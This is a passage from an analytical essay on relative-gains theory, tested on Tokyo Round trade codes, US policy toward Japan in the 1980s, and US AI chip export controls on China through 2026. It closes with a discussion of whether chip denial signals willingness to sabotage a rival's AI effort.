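| Shortage at home | limits on exports while supplies are short | the limits outlast the shortage |
| Bargaining | a measure the government offers to drop | the government refuses to trade it away |

### Grieco's test on trade rules

Grieco tested his theory in *Cooperation among Nations* (2018, first published in 1990). The Tokyo Round of world trade talks, which ended in 1979, had produced six codes on non-tariff barriers to trade, such as product standards and subsidies. Grieco examined how well the codes worked between 1980 and 1987, and whether realism or neoliberal institutionalism better explained the differences.

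Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, an unsigned set of study notes on Grieco's argument, summarises the findings. The codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well, as did the rules on duties that offset foreign subsidies. The codes on technical standards, anti-dumping and government procurement had mixed results, and the rules on subsidies themselves worked badly. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, cooperated with the United States where it was satisfied with its share of the gains and resisted where it expected the Americans to gain more.

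The conditions that neoliberals expected to promote cooperation did not explain this pattern. The committees on subsidies and procurement were the most active but the least effective, although repeated meetings should encourage cooperation. The procurement code had only mixed success, even though it had the fewest members and small groups should find cooperation easier. The EC made large absolute gains from the procurement and standards codes, yet it resisted closer cooperation on both.

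The evidence is weaker than this suggests. A committee may meet often because its members have more to quarrel about, so frequent meetings could be a result of failure. On farm subsidies, the EC expected American gains to come directly from European export earnings and farmers' incomes, but a state with k = 0 would also refuse a deal that made it poorer. In the procurement talks, the EC was concerned about shares among its own members, not between itself and the Americans. It objected to including value-added tax when measuring the size of contracts because this would have spread the burden of opening markets unevenly across member states.

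The best evidence for Grieco is the EC's refusal to extend the procurement code to state-owned enterprises. The United States had fewer of these, so the EC feared that American firms would win much new business without European firms getting equal access in return. Even here, the EC may have been holding out for a better offer. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review of Grieco's book and another, Milner (2011) observes that recent research on cooperation had tended to focus on the international system. Researchers with that focus can easily overlook domestic pressure, such as that from a farm lobby or a state-owned telephone company that wanted no foreign competition.

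The study is only limited evidence about AI. It supports the claim that governments consider what their partners gain, even when the partners are military allies. However, a government that declines a deal gives up only the benefits of that deal, so the codes don't show whether it would accept a loss to damage a partner.

### American policy towards Japan

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) looks at the US government when it was under more pressure to act. In the 1980s Japan was an American ally whose industries were catching up quickly. Mastanduno compared the American response in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. He found concern about relative gains in the debates over all three, but it influenced policy on aircraft and satellites more than on television.

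The aircraft case began when Japan planned a new fighter, the FS-X. According to Lorell (1995), in *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment*, the United States generally tried to discourage its allies from developing their own major weapons, and senior American officials began to press Japan over the fighter in the summer of 1985. The two governments agreed to develop the fighter together from an American design. Critics in Congress then objected that the project would teach Japan how to build a competitive aircraft industry. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush's administration obtained a guaranteed share of the work for American companies and tighter limits on sensitive software.

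The United States threatened trade sanctions over Japanese satellite procurement that favoured domestic suppliers. The two governments settled in June 1990 without sanctions. Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema (1999) note that the settlement is not regarded as a binding treaty but Japan has largely followed it.

High-definition television seemed to raise similar stakes. Crane argued that the choice of a television system would affect many other industries, and that a bad choice could harm the American economy and national security. The Bush administration still declined to launch a large programme to support American manufacturers.

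These cases differed in what the United States had to give up. Opening Japan's satellite market promised American companies more sales, so a government with k = 0 would also have wanted it. Limiting what Japan learned from the FS-X put some goodwill and a joint project at risk, which makes it better evidence of concern about the gap. Supporting the television industry would have required public money for uncertain results, and the government refused to spend it. But that money would have funded America's own effort, so the refusal shows doubt about industrial policy at least as much as indifference to Japan's lead.

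Washington also had different tools in each industry. It controlled the fighter technology Japan wanted and had a trade law ready to use on satellites, but it had no existing programme to revive American television manufacturing. A government with the same k may act in one industry and do nothing in another because it has a convenient tool in only one of them. A student essay published by E-International Relations quotes Mastanduno's warning that calculating relative gains can be destructive if it feeds protectionism and nationalism. Protectionism can also be hard to distinguish from concern about relative gains, since a company that wants protection has every reason to describe its competitor as a national threat.

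### American controls on AI chips

In AI, the United States has a much stronger lever. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and Chinese developers want more of them than they can get. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced chips.

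Under the new goal, any increase in the lead is worth something, even beyond the two generations that were enough under the old one. That is about as clear a statement of concern for relative gains as governments make. But it doesn't show whether the government would widen the lead by holding its rival back or by advancing America's own chip industry, for which Congress had approved about $52 billion a month earlier.

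The rules that followed in October 2022 did involve a sacrifice, because they stopped American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The table shows the main decisions since then.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | tighter |
| October 2023 | It extends the rules to slower chips designed to avoid them | tighter |
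| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which limits chip sales worldwide | tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump administration blocks the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China | tighter |
| May 2025 | It stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | looser |
| July 2025 | It allows the H20 again | looser |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the H200, a stronger chip | looser |
| May 2026 | Commerce Department says sales of the best chips to Chinese companies abroad need a licence | tighter |
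| November 2026 | It limits chip sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers | tighter |

Nvidia spent years fighting the original controls, so a wish to protect American companies does not explain them. Fear of dependence doesn't either, since the controls pushed China to depend less on the United States. Concern about the Chinese army explains them only in part, because they also covered civilian buyers. Officials could reply that a chip sold to a civilian company can end up in military use, so the military concern is hard to separate from a wish to slow Chinese AI in general.

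The Diffusion Rule went further by restricting sales to countries that were not rivals, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. The new administration withdrew the rule, which suggests that it thought this sacrifice too large. The withdrawal also had a side effect that may have been unintended. Feith (2026) explains in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, that the rule had absorbed the older restrictions on Chinese companies abroad. When enforcement stopped, Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's more advanced chips, while companies inside China could not. The Commerce Department's statement of 31 May 2026 closed that gap. Because the gap may have been a drafting error, a year of such sales is not proof of a low k.

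### The H200 and exports to date

The approval of H200 sales to China was clearly deliberate. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January 2026 rule replaced a presumption that the government would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. The rule limited shipments to China to half of what American customers received and barred sales that would reduce the American supply. The chips had to be independently tested in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff before they went on to China.

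China had received no H200s by April, according to Feith. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

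Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. According to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 or so remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

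If the $2.4 billion in sales covered 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, far below the normal price. The sales figure therefore probably leaves out most of the stock in Hong Kong, and the number of H200s that reached the mainland was probably much closer to 100,000 than to 600,000.

### Does the gap still come first?

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that the gap should come first. He considers computing power the likely deciding factor in the AI competition and China's main weak point. He cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, and that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He sees the controls as the main way to preserve that advantage and considers them worth the lost sales.

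He also rejects market share in China as a measure of success. Chips sold there help Chinese companies train better models and sell cloud services to other countries, so other American companies could later lose customers because of an American chip sale today. This part of his argument doesn't depend on k, because even a government that cared only about its own prosperity would refuse the sale if it expected the later losses to exceed the gains from the sale.

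Feith's testimony shows what supporters of denial want better than it shows what the government has wanted. Much of it lists things the administration had not done. The administration had added few Chinese companies to its trade blacklist, had barely responded to smuggling and still let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. By the rule for refused sacrifices, each omission suggests an upper limit on k, but that limit is unreliable where the obstacle was a lack of staff or the reluctance of Japan and the Netherlands, which sell China chipmaking equipment.

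The other reading is that revenue, market share and Chinese dependence on American technology now matter more. In January, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended H200 sales by saying they would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for them for months. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him complaining in April that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

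Tariff revenue is a weak motive. Even if every Hopper chip sold in the October quarter had been an H200 and the tariff had applied to the full price, it would have raised only $600 million. Keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's chips is a more plausible goal, because it would preserve Washington's leverage. A government that cares a great deal about its lead can also want that dependence.

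The two readings could also come from one government with an unchanged k. Suppose selling an older chip would gain the United States 1 and China 3, and selling a newer one would gain them 1.5 and 6. With k = 0.4, the older sale adds 0.2 to the American payoff and the newer one subtracts 0.3. The government would then approve the H200 and refuse the Blackwell, as the Trump administration did. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips. Allowing sales at that distance looks rather like the policy Sullivan said the country had abandoned.

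A fixed k is harder to reconcile with 2025, when the administration blocked the H20 in April and approved the much stronger H200 in December. The example could produce that order only if something else had changed. Possible changes include a trade truce with Beijing, Huang's access to Trump and a new view of how fast Huawei was improving. The record doesn't show which mattered most, but together they are a good reason to distrust any single estimate drawn from one year's decisions.

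### The November rules and the size of the sacrifice

On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, this time on foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced American chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the change could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. If officials expected a loss that large, they accepted it to slow China down.

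Kress said that the rules would not affect the company's total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. She had a reason to reassure investors, but if she is right, c is close to zero and even a government with a tiny k would have made the same choice. Scarcity also makes it harder to distinguish denial from own effort, because a chip that does not go to a Chinese company can go to an American one, which even a government with k = 0 would welcome.

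The 2022 controls are therefore a better guide to k than the 2026 ones, because they cost American companies sales that were harder to replace, and the government kept them in place over the industry's objections. A similar test will come when Nvidia can make more chips than its other customers want. If the administration still blocks sales to China then, a chip shortage can no longer explain the decision.

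### What the controls have constrained

The weight inferred from a sacrifice also depends on how much the rival loses, and the controls have a mixed record on this. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April, says they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale computing power harder to obtain. They have also limited China's production of advanced chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Chinese factories must print with older machines in several passes, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

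Some of the shortage has nothing to do with export controls. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even with unrestricted access to American chips, Chinese companies could not have afforded nearly as many as their American rivals. An analyst who attributes the whole shortage to the controls will overestimate d and so underestimate the k needed to justify them.

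Chinese developers have also found ways around the limits. Chan describes models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, and methods of storing numbers less precisely to save memory. Some developers have trained their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, although he thinks this explains only part of their progress. Feith cites estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. These methods help explain why the leading Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones.

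Chan and Feith disagree about the longer term. Chan thinks the 2022 and 2023 controls, together with earlier ones, led China to greatly speed up its effort to make its own chips. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. Chan expects the controls to slow China for a while but not stop it, and they may eventually speed up its chip industry.

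Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without any comparable American controls, so it would have pursued chips anyway. These examples show that China can push into an industry without being provoked by controls, but not that the controls had no effect on how fast it pursued chips. Beijing has refused to admit most H200s, which suggests that it sees foreign chips as competition for Huawei. This supports Chan's argument in part, because the controls gave Huawei customers it might not have won, but it also supports Feith's, because Beijing has been willing to shield Huawei even when Washington is ready to sell.

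Chan reports plans for 750,000 of Huawei's latest chips in 2026. Feith's source puts Huawei's production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of a much more powerful Nvidia chip, so the two figures are closer than they look.

The main consequence for the payoff formula is that d changes over time. A control might set the rival back 0.3 units in its first two years, after which the rival regains 0.1 a year as its own industry grows. Officials who looked two years ahead could accept a loss to their own country that would look foolish over ten. The modelling described earlier, in which export controls lower both countries' incomes, adds to the doubt about whether officials knew what the controls would do.

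### China's countermeasures

China has responded by threatening retaliation as well as by building factories. In 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. Feith says the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. China could make a credible threat because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic and military products, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exporting them.

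The episode is weak evidence about k, because the administration had thought the rule worth having and dropped it when the expected penalty rose. It is more relevant to sabotage. If a threat of economic retaliation was enough to make the government reverse a lawful rule about subsidiaries, the prospect of retaliation should deter it at least as strongly from a secret attack that would achieve no more. This comparison would fail if the attack was expected to stop something the government feared far more than evasion by a few subsidiaries.

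Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports make the export figures hard to interpret. Between January and November, Washington was willing to sell many more chips than China imported, so deliveries alone make a fairly permissive American licence look like a strict embargo. China gave up computing power that its companies wanted. Because it did so by limiting its own purchases, fear of dependence explains the decision better than a wish to hurt Nvidia. Feith suggests other possibilities. Some officials may have wanted Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's chips, and others may have been holding out for Blackwells or getting better chips by other routes.

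Beijing also left its companies exposed to the November rules by keeping most of each company's H200s outside the mainland. A Chinese company that ran licensed chips in a foreign data centre may be losing that option too. After the announcement, the Chinese commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them. If China answers with new limits on rare earths, Washington's response will be more informative than the rules themselves, because keeping the rules would then require a real sacrifice.

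### From denial to sabotage

A government that has accepted losses to deny its rival chips has shown that it values the rival's setback, but not that it would take the added risks of sabotage. Suppose it values each unit the rival loses at half a unit of its own, and a measure would make the rival lose 0.2 units and the government 0.05. As an export control, the measure is worth 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 to the government. As an act of sabotage with a 10% chance of provoking a response that sets the government back 1 unit, it is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. The government would choose the export control and reject the sabotage, even though it puts the same weight on the gap in both cases.

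Denial is also easier to reverse than an attack. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China and allowed them again within three months, and in the meantime it could use the ban in negotiations. It could not have offered to undo an attack in exchange for rare earths. Some of what looks like willingness to hurt China may therefore be a wish for bargaining leverage.

The case of Iran gives firmer evidence that governments are ready to use sabotage. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant with a computer worm that came to light in 2010, when sanctions were already in force. So a government can add sabotage to denial when denial seems too slow. But Iran was much less able to retaliate than China is, and the American government saw an Iranian bomb as a specific danger with a rough date attached. An analyst should ask whether officials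 have come to see a Chinese AI project the same way, which export controls don't show.

Decisions to loosen export controls are more informative about a government's motive for sabotage than decisions to impose them. A government that will sell its rival a capability for a modest return has little reason to take the risk of secretly destroying that capability. The American decision to allow H200 sales to China is therefore evidence against a strong motive to sabotage ordinary Chinese AI. It is much weaker evidence about a project that officials believed could bring China a decisive advantage, because nobody has offered to sell China that kind of advantage.

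With a = 1 and equal capabilities, a government that valued the positional prize, B, at 40 would sacrifice up to 0.91 units of its own capability to reduce its rival's by one unit. If it valued the prize at 4, it would sacrifice at most half a unit. A government acting on the higher value would be unlikely to have approved the H200, shelved the Affiliates Rule and left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips until November 2026. So either 40 is too high an estimate of B for the United States, or American officials have been acting on a lower one. In the second case, a single frightening demonstration could persuade them to adopt the higher one.
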